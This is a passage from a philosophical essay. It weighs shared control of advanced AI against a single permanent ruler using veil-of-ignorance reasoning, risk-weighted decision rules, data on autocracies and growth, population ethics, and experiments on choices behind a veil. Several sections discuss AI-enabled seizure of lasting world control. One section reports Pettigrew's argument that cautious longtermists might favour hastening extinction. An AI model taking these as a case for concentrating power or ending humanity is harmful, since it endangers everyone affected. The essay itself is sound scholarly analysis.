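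- **Short-termism.** Politicians want to win the next election, so they prefer policies with visible benefits now and costs that fall on people who can't vote yet. Some also depend financially on organisations with short-term goals.

Porter and Gibbons claim only that it's doubtful whether democracy always handles existential risk best, not that it handles it badly. They compare the parties to a man who has to bet on several horse races in a hurry and has seen only one horse, a colt hobbling past with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in even worse condition, but he has reason to doubt that the colt will win every race. Similarly, the parties have a significant, though perhaps not decisive, reason to drop the requirement that everyone have an equal say in politics.

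The proposed alternative is *political experimentalism*, which would let societies try some non-democratic systems and compare the results. These might include epistocracy, which gives more political influence to people who know more, and lottocracy, which chooses legislators by lot. The systems would still have to respect the rest of Rawls's principles, including freedom of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle. Any political inequality would therefore have to benefit the people with less power.

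### Replies on behalf of democracy

One reply is that many ignorant voters can make a good decision together. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the electorate grows. If each voter has a 51% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time. Porter and Gibbons answer that voters don't decide independently, and that on many important questions they probably have less than an even chance of being right. In that case, the theorem implies that a larger electorate makes the majority less reliable. If each voter has a 49% chance, a majority of 10,001 is right only about 2% of the time. They add that the correct answer is often not on the ballot.

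Reformers have also proposed ways to make democracies care more about the future, such as constitutional protections for later generations, an official who enforces them, quotas for young legislators, extra weight for young people's votes, and assemblies chosen by lot. Porter and Gibbons reply that most of these reforms would give the future more weight without making voters better informed. Youth quotas and weighted votes also violate equal political liberty, so a defender of that principle can't easily support them. This reply is weaker against assemblies chosen by lot, whose members would have time to hear experts and deliberate. Porter and Gibbons concede that these assemblies look more promising, and object mainly that reformers would give them only limited powers and that stricter selection might do better.

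The most natural reply is that existing democracies do better than existing dictatorships. They are richer and less prone to famine, and some researchers think they handle climate change better. Porter and Gibbons answer that liberal institutions, rather than elections, may explain these advantages, and that today's dictatorships aren't the kind of system they have in mind. That is a fair defence of epistocracy and lottocracy, but not of rule by one person, which would be much closer to today's dictatorships.

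Their argument gives almost no support to a permanent ruler. They explicitly exclude autocratic and arbitrary government, and a ruler who kept the highest office for himself would violate fair equality of opportunity. They also count universal oppression from which humanity could never recover as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, rule by one person in the example carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe, and shared control carries a 5% risk. Government by informed citizens or randomly chosen legislators would still be shared control, so their argument is mainly a reason to choose carefully among forms of shared control.

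A defender of one ruler could still use their premises. If shared control had Ord's one-in-six chance of collapse and a ruler removed that risk, shared control would score 41.7 with r(p) = p², and the moderately cautious chooser would accept the ruler. But a ruler couldn't remove all of it, because Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including permanent oppression, which rule by one person makes more likely. For that chooser to be indifferent, the ruler would need a 70% chance of being good and would have to cut the risk of collapse from one in six to about 8%.

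### Experiments that nobody can end

Experimentalism requires people to be able to stop an experiment that isn't working. Porter and Gibbons don't specify how long an experiment should last or how to judge its success. This may matter little if one country tries lottocracy while its neighbours don't, but it matters much more if one ruler has lasting control of the whole world, because there would be no other society to compare his with and his subjects couldn't dismiss him.

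The experiment could instead have a time limit, with an assembly or an AI system empowered to remove the ruler. But if either could actually remove him, he would be sharing control with it. If he commanded the army in the meantime, he might refuse to go, the same problem treaties face once one side has pulled ahead.

Even an experiment that people could end might teach them little about existential risk. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade. A ruler who halved it would reduce the risk over a ten-year trial to about 0.25%, and people would almost certainly observe no collapse with or without him. Porter and Gibbons recognise that nobody can wait for a catastrophe to see which system prevents it, so they suggest judging systems by how well they handle complex, long-term problems in general. That would be informative about epistocracy, but less so about one man with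 absolute power, who might govern sensibly during a trial and change once it was over.

### What the record of autocracies shows

The running example assumes that rule by one person has a wide spread of outcomes, from 10 to 90, and a higher average than shared control. Historical data on economic growth support the wide spread better than the higher average.

*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen 2018) compares growth in income per person across 184 countries, with some records going back to 1789. Knutsen counts a country as democratic if it has free and fair multi-party elections and scores above a threshold on an index of electoral democracy. Each observation in the table is one country's average annual growth over a decade.

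| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Growth at the 10th percentile | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| Growth at the 5th percentile | −2.7% | −0.5% |

In the worst 5% of autocratic decades, incomes fell by about a quarter or more, compared with about 5% or more in the worst 5% of democratic decades. The fastest growth also happened in autocracies. Between 1950 and 2000, the relatively autocratic countries ranged from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where income per person shrank by nearly 2% a year, to Taiwan, where it grew by nearly 6%. No relatively democratic country's economy shrank over the half-century as a whole.

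Some of the difference comes from the countries rather than their governments. When Knutsen compares each country only with itself at other times, and allows for its income and for worldwide conditions in each year, autocracy still adds about five percentage points to the 34% baseline chance that the economy will be shrinking five years later. But the link between autocracy and volatile growth weakens. It remains statistically significant when he uses the index of how democratic a country is, but not when he simply classifies countries as democracies or autocracies.

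Who rules seems to explain part of the spread. Knutsen describes a study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of leaders who died of natural causes in office. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so any change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after the deaths of democratic leaders, and the effect appeared stronger for autocrats who faced fewer constraints. A ruler whose AI systems did all the work and the fighting would face fewer constraints than any of these autocrats, so the spread might be even wider.

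The evidence on averages is less settled. A few recent studies find that autocracies develop faster on average, while others find that democracies do, according to Knutsen's *Business case for democracy* (2026). *Democracy versus dictatorship*, a working paper about medium-term spells of fast and slow growth, reports that democracies are likely to prevent large collapses but don't necessarily do better when growth accelerates. Autocracies run by a party do better than democracies in those good spells. This gives only modest support to rule by one person, because a party can restrain its leader. In Knutsen's data, single-party regimes grew faster than regimes built around one person, and about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than monarchies. But he found no sign that autocracies grew faster when a stronger legislature checked the ruler.

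If these patterns carried over, the spread of 10 to 90 would remain, but it would be less clear that one ruler is better on average. If we therefore put the chance of a good ruler below 59%, even the risk-neutral chooser would prefer shared control, despite its 5% risk of collapse.

Historical growth figures for autocracies and democracies should be applied to humanity's long-term future with care. Income isn't welfare, and a country can grow quickly while its government murders people. Past autocrats also ruled alongside other countries, so their subjects could sometimes flee and their failures usually came to an end, whereas a world ruler's would not. The data cover power-sharing within countries, but sharing control of advanced AI might mean a treaty between rival powers, which could fail in ways that no single democracy does. Most importantly, humanity has never suffered an existential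 collapse, so we can't tell from two centuries of growth figures whether the probability of one under shared control is 5% or 0.05%.

### Whether a ruler would come to have good values

Past autocrats didn't have superintelligent advisers. Perhaps a ruler who did would work out what makes a future good, come to care about it, and bring it about. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay on convergence held this view. If they are right, the ruler's identity would matter much less than it has in the past, and the chance of a good ruler could be well above 70%. The chooser with r(p) = p² would prefer the ruler to shared control, with its 5% risk of collapse, once that chance reached about 74%.

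One argument for convergence is that people already agree about a lot. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom. Forethought replies that these goods are useful for nearly any purpose, so people can agree about them while having different ultimate aims. Once technology has provided them, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences would want increasingly different lives for people. Forethought compares this to two people who start in the same place and walk in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles.

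People also agree because they face pressure to conform. The Mormon Church officially abandoned polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler with lasting control of the world would face no such pressure. So even if outside pressure has improved people's values in the past, it wouldn't improve his.

Superintelligent advice might not help much either. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether their goals are wrong. A ruler could do the same with AI. He might also reject conclusions he would have reached himself after a million years of thought, because they seem alien to him now.

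A ruler with great wealth could become more generous because he has nothing left to want for himself. Forethought thinks this argument has some force, but notes that the world's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what they would earn from a 5% return.

Forethought's main argument doesn't depend on psychology of this kind. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, they may well be strange and demanding. A ruler might learn them without caring, or avoid learning them because he would then have to care. If there are no such truths, there's little reason to expect a ruler's reflections to lead him to the same views as anyone else. For example, two rulers who both became hedonists would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences were best.

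If one person in a hundred would reach the right values after reflection, a ruler picked at random has a 1% chance of being such a person, while a group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. That person could then trade with the others to get some of what they value. But if bargaining turned to threats and some group carried them out, the outcome of shared control could be well below 0. Even if that outcome were worth −50, the chooser with r(p) = p² would still narrowly prefer shared control to one ruler, as long as its chance stayed at 5%.

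These doubts mostly concern whether a ruler would achieve a near-best future, which Forethought thinks is a narrow target. A good outcome in the running example requires much less. A ruler with mistaken views about the ideal use of distant galaxies could still give everyone on Earth a welfare of 90. So a failure to converge wouldn't make him a tyrant. It would mainly lower the value of the good outcome for people who care about more than his subjects' welfare. Whether he is a tyrant depends more on his character and how he came to power.

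### Correcting mistakes

Shared control doesn't need to start with good values or good policies if people can change them later. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democratic government are the best way to manage the far future, partly because democracies let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies. Election losers accept the result because they expect another chance to win.

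This also weakens the objection that voters are ignorant. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. Suppose the ruler and each new government both have a 70% chance of being good, and that voters always re-elect a good government but vote out a bad one only half the time. With five-year terms, people would live under bad governments for an average of about four years before settling on a good one. Under one ruler, they have a 30% chance of living under a bad government forever. Real governments can also turn bad after a good start, which makes the ability to remove them more valuable.

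Goldstein and Salib think the argument will become stronger in the far future, because uncertainty about policy will be greater and a dictator who lived for centuries could entrench a mistake for much longer. In response to the worry that people will avoid unwelcome moral truths, they argue that someone who avoids every challenge to their values has to cut themselves off from others, and so risks falling behind in a competitive world. But a ruler without competitors could ignore other people's arguments without that risk, so the response applies only to shared control.

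Some mistakes can't be corrected, however. Nobody can vote out a government after an extinction, and voters who react to visible failures may never notice that their government has been running a small risk of extinction. Error correction is therefore a good reason to trust the 60, since it lets people recover from ordinary bad decisions, but a much weaker reason to think the 5% is too high.

Goldstein and Salib's separate argument about conflict does bear on the 5%. They draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a poor majority threatens to revolt and a rich elite promises to share its wealth. The poor don't believe the promise, because the elite could break it once the danger had passed. Giving everyone a vote lets the majority set taxes itself, which makes the promise credible and revolt less likely. Goldstein and Salib add that leaders will have even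 more reason to make credible promises if technology puts powerful weapons within reach of ordinary citizens, a possibility Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis.

The same possibility can also count against shared control, because better promises won't stop somebody who wants to cause destruction. If a million people could each build a weapon capable of ending civilisation, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 9.5%. That is just above the 9.4% at which the chooser with r(p) = p² would switch to one ruler. Her choice therefore depends heavily on whether people who share control could police such weapons as well as a single ruler could. A treaty that allowed inspections might be enough, and a ruler's own officials and AI systems would also have access to dangerous technology.

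Democratic institutions could also turn into rule by one person. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI systems would be cheap to copy and easy to design with particular political views. If each had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy elections. They suggest denying the vote to AI systems that only do their owners' bidding and capping the other AI systems' total share of votes.

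They illustrate their overall case with a choice between two strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power and has a 20% chance of achieving half the value of the best possible future, but otherwise achieves nothing. The other preserves markets and democracy and is certain to achieve 45%. The expected values are 10% and 45%, so the liberal strategy is better even without unusual caution about risk. It would still be better if it were certain to achieve only 15%.

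The result depends on the inputs, though. Good rulers in this case do only slightly better than democracy, 50% against 45%, so the group would need a 90% chance of success to break even, and it will probably fail. In the running example, a good ruler is more likely than not and does 1.5 times as well as shared control. Goldstein and Salib also assume that liberal institutions can't collapse, but their conclusion doesn't need this, since the liberal strategy would still do better on average with a 77% chance of achieving nothing. The risk of collapse decides the choice only for someone who already thinks that a good ruler is fairly likely and would do much better than people who share control.

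## Who stands behind the veil: future people and population size

The collapse in the last section left everyone with a welfare of 0. But if a collapse kills everyone, billions of people who would have lived later never exist, and it isn't clear that they have any welfare, even 0. The same difficulty arises whenever a choice affects how many people there will be. Someone behind the veil can imagine not knowing which of ten billion people she is. If one arrangement leads to ten billion people and another to a hundred billion, she also has to decide whether she might be someone who exists under only one of them.

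### Why the choice changes who exists

Parfit (1984) argues that if your parents hadn't conceived a child within about a month of when they conceived you, you would never have existed, because any child they had would have grown from different cells. Lasting control of advanced AI would affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After some generations, a world under one ruler would probably contain none of the people who would have lived under shared control.

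If the number of people stays the same, the veil still works, because the chooser can give herself an equal chance of filling each place, whoever fills it. But it becomes harder to justify a choice to each person. The tyrant's subject in an earlier section asked why previous generations hadn't kept control shared. If his parents met only because of the tyrant's rule, those generations could reply that he would otherwise never have existed. He can hardly complain, unless his life isn't worth living. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, concludes that our reasons for choosing the better future in such cases must be impersonal, meaning that we don't owe it to anyone in particular.

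The level at which a life stops being worth living therefore matters. From here on, 0 marks that level, and a life below 0 is worse than not existing.

### Whom could the chooser turn out to be?

Suppose shared control would lead to 10 billion people with a welfare of 60 each, while a single ruler would lead to 100 billion people with a welfare of 50 each, perhaps because he settles other planets faster. Suppose also, for now, that there is no chance he is a tyrant.

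The chooser could assume that she is someone alive now. These people exist whatever she chooses, and if they fare the same as everyone else, she prefers shared control by 60 to 50. But she then has no self-interested reason to care about anyone who comes later, so she would accept an arrangement that gave people alive now 61 and everyone after them 10. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might soon let people stop ageing, so people who care a lot about their own survival may want it to arrive in their lifetimes. A chooser who could only be one of them might accept a large risk to later generations to get it sooner.

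Alternatively, the chooser could assume that she will be one of the people who exist under whichever arrangement she picks. She then ranks arrangements by average welfare, as Harsanyi does, and again prefers shared control, by 60 to 50. *Reframing Average Utilitarianism*, a forum post, compares a world of a million people at 10 with a world of 100 people at 11. A random citizen would rather live in the smaller world, even if it had only one citizen. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), a blog post, accepts the average view, partly because the veil cannot work if the chooser might also be one of infinitely many possible people who never exist.

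But someone who is certain to exist isn't impartial about how many people there should be, just as someone who knew she would be one of a tyrant's favourites wouldn't be impartial about tyranny. In the example, the person who is certain to exist gives no weight to the good lives that 90 billion more people would have under the ruler.

Average welfare also gives odd results when the size of the population is uncertain. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Ann lives alone (heads) or alongside nine other people who each have welfare 50 (tails). We can choose whether she gets 100 on heads and 0 on tails, or the reverse. Her chances are the same either way, and so are the other people's lives. Yet expected average welfare is 72.5 if she gets 100 on heads and 27.5 if she gets it on tails. Expected total welfare is 275 in both cases. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual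 Dominance* (2023) argues for expected total welfare partly from a principle about risks to people who are sure to exist. Both expected average welfare and maximin violate this principle.

Finally, the chooser could assume she is equally likely to be any of the 100 billion people who might exist, and count non-existence as 0. Under shared control she then has a 10% chance of a life at 60, for an expected value of 6, while under one ruler she is certain of a life at 50. Each cell of the table lists shared control's score first.

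| Rule | She is sure to exist | She is one of 100 billion possible people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 60 against 50 | 6 against 50 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 60 against 50 | 0.6 against 50 |
| Maximin | 60 against 50 | 0 against 50 |

Caution now strengthens the case for one ruler, because not existing is the worst thing that can happen to the chooser. Under expected utility, this method ranks the arrangements by total welfare, 600 billion against 5 trillion, because it divides both totals by the same number of possible people. If the two arrangements would contain entirely different people, there are 110 billion possible people, and the expected-utility scores fall to about 5.5 and 45.5 without changing the ranking. Maximin can then no longer rank the arrangements, because each one leaves out some possible people.

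The total view has its own unwelcome result, called the repugnant conclusion. It ranks 6 trillion lives at a welfare of 1, each barely worth living, above the ruler's 100 billion good lives. Its verdict also depends on which welfare level is set as 0, the point above which a life is worth living. If that point were about 49 on the original scale, shared control would win, because the ruler's enormous population would gain almost nothing from existing.

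Another objection is that non-existence has no welfare level. Mogensen finds it no more credible that people who don't exist have a welfare of 0 than that logic has a temperature.

### Rawls's contemporaries

Rawls avoids the question of who might exist. The people in his original position know they all belong to the same generation, but they don't know which one.

The parties can't affect what earlier generations did, so if they are self-interested, they have no reason to save for later ones. To give them a reason, Rawls assumed in *A Theory of Justice* that they care about their near descendants. He later replaced this assumption with the requirement that the parties must want earlier generations to have followed the same principle. Porter and Gibbons rely on this requirement.

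Rawls argues that people behind the veil would choose a *just savings principle*, which requires each generation to pass on just institutions and enough wealth to sustain them. Poor generations need to save less than rich ones, and once just institutions are secure, no generation has to make later ones richer. A generation also must not help its own worst-off members by using up what it owes its successors.

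Rawls doesn't apply the difference principle between generations, and a small example shows why. Suppose every generation has 20 on an index of primary goods if nobody saves, but if the first generation saves, it has 15 and every later generation has 60. Maximin always rules out saving, because 15 is less than 20 and nobody can compensate the first generation. With r(p) = p² and ten equally large generations, Buchak's chooser would save, because saving scores 51.45 and not saving scores 20.

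One criticism of the original version is that assuming the parties care about their descendants presupposes the concern for the future that the argument was meant to justify. That care may also extend only to grandchildren, whereas a permanent ruler would affect everyone after them. In the revised version, the parties consider what they would want earlier generations to have done. This avoids both problems, but real generations inherit whatever their predecessors actually did.

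A deeper problem is that the parties already exist, so they have no way to compare 10 billion people with 100 billion. The savings principle covers what a generation owes its successors, but not whether it should have any. It does clearly rule out installing a permanent ruler. For Rawls, that would be wrong however many people the ruler's empire supported, because it would leave later generations without equal political liberty.

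### Futures worse than not existing

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the ruler is a tyrant whose 100 billion subjects have lives at −50. Otherwise their lives are at 50, as before.

One ruler now gives an expected welfare of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20. The score is −50 + 0.49 × 100 = −1 with r(p) = p², and −50 with maximin. A chooser who is sure to exist prefers shared control under every rule, because it scores 60. Among choosers who might not exist, the risk-neutral one still prefers one ruler, by 20 to 6, but the two cautious ones now prefer shared control, which scores 0.6 with r(p) = p² and 0 with maximin.

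The score of −1 also means that the chooser with r(p) = p² would rather nobody existed than accept the ruler. A maximin chooser would prefer an empty world if there were any chance of lives below 0.

Counting possible people makes even shared control look dangerous to a cautious chooser. Suppose there is a small chance that the 10 billion people under shared control have lives at −50 instead of 60. With r(p) = p², shared control then scores below an empty world if that chance is more than about 5%. With a trillion possible people instead of 100 billion, the limit would be about 0.6%. The limits are this low because r(p) = p² shrinks a small chance of the best outcome but nearly doubles the weight on a small chance of the worst. At the 5% limit, the chooser has about a 9.5% chance of a good life and a 0.5% chance of a bad one, and each gets a weight of roughly 1%. The limit depends on the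 number of possible people, which nobody has a principled way to count, and this seems a strong reason not to combine Buchak's rule with counting them.

The average view has a different problem when lives are very bad. Suppose 10 billion people have a welfare level of −60. Adding 90 billion people at −50 raises the average to −51, so a chooser who is sure to exist would approve of creating 90 billion miserable people.

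### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, combines total welfare with Buchak's decision rule, without using the veil. Longtermists think the most urgent priority is ensuring that humanity has a long and good future. Pettigrew argues that if they also care about risk, their own values may imply that they should hasten human extinction instead. He doesn't endorse this conclusion and remains undecided, but he expects many people to take it as a reason to reject one of the premises.

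His model has four futures. One unit of welfare is a year of life at a very high level of happiness.

| Future | Total welfare | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

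In the miserable future most people suffer constantly, "perhaps because they are enslaved to serve the interests of a small oligarchy".

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which raises the probability of a peaceful and painless extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund is clearly better by expected utility, since it adds about a billion units. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life.

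But suppose the donor has the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, so that a coin flip between 100 and 0 is worth about 35 to her. She then gives the happy future a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one a weight of 15 in 100 million, although the miserable one is a hundred times less likely. Extinction would prevent both, and avoiding the miserable future matters more to her than losing the happy one. She should therefore give to the Quiet End Foundation. In this model, she switches to this choice when k in r(p) = pᵏ is about 1.4, only slightly above the 1.32 at which a chooser rejects one ruler in the running example.

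Pettigrew then argues that this may apply even to donors who aren't cautious themselves. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to attempt a stretch where a fall would badly injure them all. Five would go on and three would turn back, but she can't ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. When a choice could harm people, he would use an average of their attitudes to risk that gives extra weight to cautious attitudes. This is milder than Buchak's default, and would allow a government to build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people would refuse the risk. But most people are quite cautious, and he expects future people to be too.

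### How much depends on the model

Pettigrew finds that the result holds for k of 1.5 or more whatever the probability of extinction, and also for much larger or smaller effects of the donation. The result is less secure if the happy future has extra value, for example from great art and science. At k = 1.5 the Happy Future Fund wins if this extra value makes the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, but at k = 1.6 even a factor of 8 isn't enough. The fund also wins fairly easily at k = 1.5 if donations can improve whatever future there is, though at k = 2 the improvement would have to be dramatic.

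The argument also depends on both extreme futures being very unlikely. If both become more probable, with the happy future still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, preventing extinction becomes the better choice once the happy future's probability exceeds about 0.01% at k = 1.5, or about 1% at k = 2. Someone who thinks a very good long future is a realistic possibility, and a miserable one a hundred times less likely, can therefore be fairly cautious and still want humanity to survive.

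Mogensen replies that the ideal of respecting other people's attitudes to risk requires us to look at each person's own prospects, whereas Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each future and then applies a shared risk function. The two methods can disagree, as the examples with Ann and Bob showed. If a person doesn't exist in some of the possible futures, her own prospect has no risk-weighted value, so the ideal gives no guidance. We could apply the ideal only to people who are sure to exist, but then it would be largely irrelevant to the long-term future.

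One could instead score each possible population's prospects given that it exists, and then combine the scores. Mogensen gives a counterexample from Timothy Luke Williamson. Two gambles are identical except that the second adds a person with a life worth living in one of three equally likely outcomes. The method scores the first gamble at 6.67 and the second at 4.56, because the extra person gives two outcomes the same population, and the method then merges them.

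Pettigrew has replied that we need to justify to people only the risk function we use, not the choice that results from it. Mogensen answers that this would hardly satisfy people who all wanted a different choice. He seems right, but his objection doesn't affect a donor who is acting on her own caution, because she doesn't need to claim that she is respecting anyone else's attitude.

A more practical reply is that moving some probability from the miserable future to the mediocre one is better than moving it to extinction, however cautious she is, because the mediocre future is better than extinction. Attempts to end humanity could also backfire, since a war or an engineered disease that left survivors might make a miserable future more likely.

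Handfield raises a similar worry with a different argument in *A good exit*. He argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that impartial reasons will probably eventually favour hastening its end. If so, the veil would hide the attachments that give people most reason to prolong the species.

### A tyrant nobody can remove

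In the original running example, a tyrant leaves people at 10, so their lives are still worth living and caution gives no reason to prefer extinction to his rule. If his subjects' lives could be worse than not existing, the gamble would be worse than an empty world once their lives fell below a certain level. With a 70% chance of a good ruler who gives everyone 90, that level is −210 for a risk-neutral chooser and about −86 for a risk-averse one with r(p) = p².

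Shared control is still better than both the gamble and extinction, so the cautious chooser's first conclusion should be to avoid the ruler. She prefers extinction only if shared control is itself likely enough to end in permanent misery. With r(p) = p² and a bad outcome of −100, that chance would have to be more than about 21%. Pettigrew's donor reacts to a chance of one in ten million because Pettigrew's model treats nearly all the other futures as worth very little by comparison.

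The ruler who scored −1 above, with a 30% chance of leaving everyone at −50, scored so low mostly because his rule was permanent. If people could remove him after five years, as in the section on Rawls, a bad ruler would leave them with a lifetime welfare of 49, and the gamble would score about 49.5. A permanent ruler could also block every way his subjects might end their misery, including having no children. For a cautious longtermist, then, preventing such a regime achieves what the Quiet End Foundation promises, without giving up the happy future.

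### Animals and digital minds

The veil could also hide whether you are human. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the vast majority of minds that will ever exist will be digital, and that some could suffer. Their suffering might be invisible, since they may have no face or voice. Developers might also create such minds by accident while training AI systems.

Suppose shared control gives 10 billion humans a welfare of 60, but the world also contains 90 billion digital workers at −10. A chooser with an equal chance of being any of them has an expected welfare of −3. She scores this world at −9.3 with r(p) = p² and at −10 with maximin. These scores depend on whether the digital workers have any welfare, which nobody yet knows how to establish. Bostrom and colleagues add that treatment that would wrong a person might not wrong a mind with different interests.

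Neither arrangement clearly protects such minds better. Competing jurisdictions might weaken their protections to attract business. A single ruler could prevent this, but he could also mistreat billions of these minds without anyone knowing. A wealthy ruler who cared even slightly about animals would eventually discourage factory farming, because doing so would cost him almost nothing, but one who didn't care at all never would.

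Digital minds could also reverse the population sizes in this section's example. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds can copy themselves so quickly that, without population controls, average income could fall to barely enough to survive on. Shared control might then be the arrangement with the huge population and the lower welfare. Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who creates a mind to first set aside enough money to give it a decent life.

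Counting these minds doesn't answer Pettigrew's argument. If it multiplies the value of every future by the same amount, the ranking of the futures stays the same. If the extra minds exist only in the long futures, extinction looks even better to the cautious donor, because the miserable future then contains more misery. Pettigrew also notes that average human welfare has risen greatly over the past few centuries, while the welfare of farm animals has fallen sharply and their numbers have grown.

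## What people choose behind a veil in experiments

To approximate the veil, researchers show participants several ways of dividing some money and ask them to choose one without knowing which share they will get. Evidence about how cautious people are bears directly on what Harsanyi's observer would choose. For reasons given earlier, it can't refute Rawls, though it might cast doubt on whether real people could reach the agreement he describes. Buchak's argument depends on how cautious the most cautious reasonable people are, which an average can't show.

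### Groups that chose how to share income

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students read about four principles for distributing income and passed a test on them. Most also made practice choices that paid a dollar for every $10,000 of annual income. Each group then discussed the principles, typically for about 25 minutes, and tried to agree on one. The experimenters used the group's principle to pick an income distribution and gave each student a random place in it. If a group couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

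The table shows the choices of the 81 groups that settled on a principle, and the principle that individual students ranked first before and after.

| Principle | Groups choosing it | Students ranking it first at the start | Students ranking it first after the group's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average income, with a guaranteed floor | 63 | 57% | 70% |
| Highest average income | 10 | 20% | 19% |
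| Highest average income, with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest | 7 | 13% | 7% |
| Highest possible floor | 1 | 10% | 4% |

Maximizing average income represented Harsanyi's view, and maximizing the lowest income represented Rawls's. Few groups chose either. But Harsanyi's observer averages utilities, not incomes, so if each extra dollar does her less good than the last, she won't favor maximizing average income either. One of the practice problems shows how much this matters. The incomes are in thousands of dollars, and the last three rows assume that each class contains a fifth of the population.

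| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Medium high | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Average income | **21.6** | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.2 |
| Worth for certain, with logarithmic utility | 20.0 | 19.4 | **20.4** | 18.0 |
| Buchak's rule on income, r(p) = p² | 17.3 | 17.2 | **17.8** | 16.9 |

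Someone who wants the highest average income picks distribution 1, and someone who wants the highest minimum income picks distribution 4. A group that sets a floor of $14,000 and then maximises the average picks distribution 3, as do an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility and Buchak's chooser. The popularity of the floor therefore counts against maximin and against maximising average income, but we can't tell from it whether people choose like Buchak's chooser or like a cautious version of Harsanyi's.

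The discussions suggest that students weren't simply following one of these rules. They worried about people starving, but also about taking away the incentive to work and about taxing people who had earned their money. In one group that chose the highest average, a student behaved like the impartial spectator of Hume and Smith, saying he was looking at the problem as "some kind of god" and refusing to imagine himself in any of the positions. Another behaved more like a person behind the veil, saying, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom."

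Attitudes to risk explained little of the variation in the floors that groups chose. Average floors were between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities and about $19,700 in Warsaw. Location and the students' general support for redistribution together explained more than half of the variation. This suggests that people's political views can still affect their choices behind the veil, which is expected, since participants still know who they are and what they believe.

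It is also hard to tell how much the veil contributed. Most students already favoured a floor when they first read about the principles. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that group discussion raised support for it from 58% to 70%, while support didn't change when they imposed the principle without discussion. This measures the effect of discussion, but none of their variations told students their income class before they chose, so there is no comparison with people outside the veil.

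### Separating caution from dislike of inequality

People might choose a more equal distribution because they fear ending up at the bottom, or because they dislike inequality even when they are sure of doing well. *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Hörisch, 2008) reports an experiment designed to separate the two motives.

One player divides 12 units of money with another, who has no say. Each unit given away loses half its value, so the first player can keep all 12, or give away 8 and leave both with 4. Participants faced different versions of this choice:

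- In the ordinary version, the person deciding knows that she is the one dividing the money.
- In the veil version, she decides on the division first and then has an equal chance of getting either player's share.
- In the risk version, she again has an equal chance of either share, but there is no second player, and nobody receives the other share.

The last two versions involve the same gamble and differ only in whether another person is present, so caution can't explain why someone would give up more in the veil version than in the risk version. Of the 167 participants, 131 faced both versions.

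People chose more equal divisions behind the veil than when they knew their role, but only a minority chose the equal split that maximin requires. Men's choices didn't differ significantly between the veil and risk versions, so for most of them the veil seems to have introduced only risk. Women were more cautious than men and also gave up more when another person was involved. The published version, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), reports that many participants wanted equality for its own sake as well as for insurance.

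The result puts a limit on how cautious most participants were. Suppose each extra unit of money is worth no more to someone than the one before. Under Buchak's rule, she should choose the equal split if she gives a 50% chance a weight of less than one third, and a less equal split if she gives it more than that. With r(p) = p², the weight is a quarter, so she should choose the equal split, as someone following maximin would. Most participants didn't, although a dislike of inequality would also have pushed them towards it. They were therefore less cautious, at least about small sums, than the chooser in the running example who scores one ruler at 49.2.

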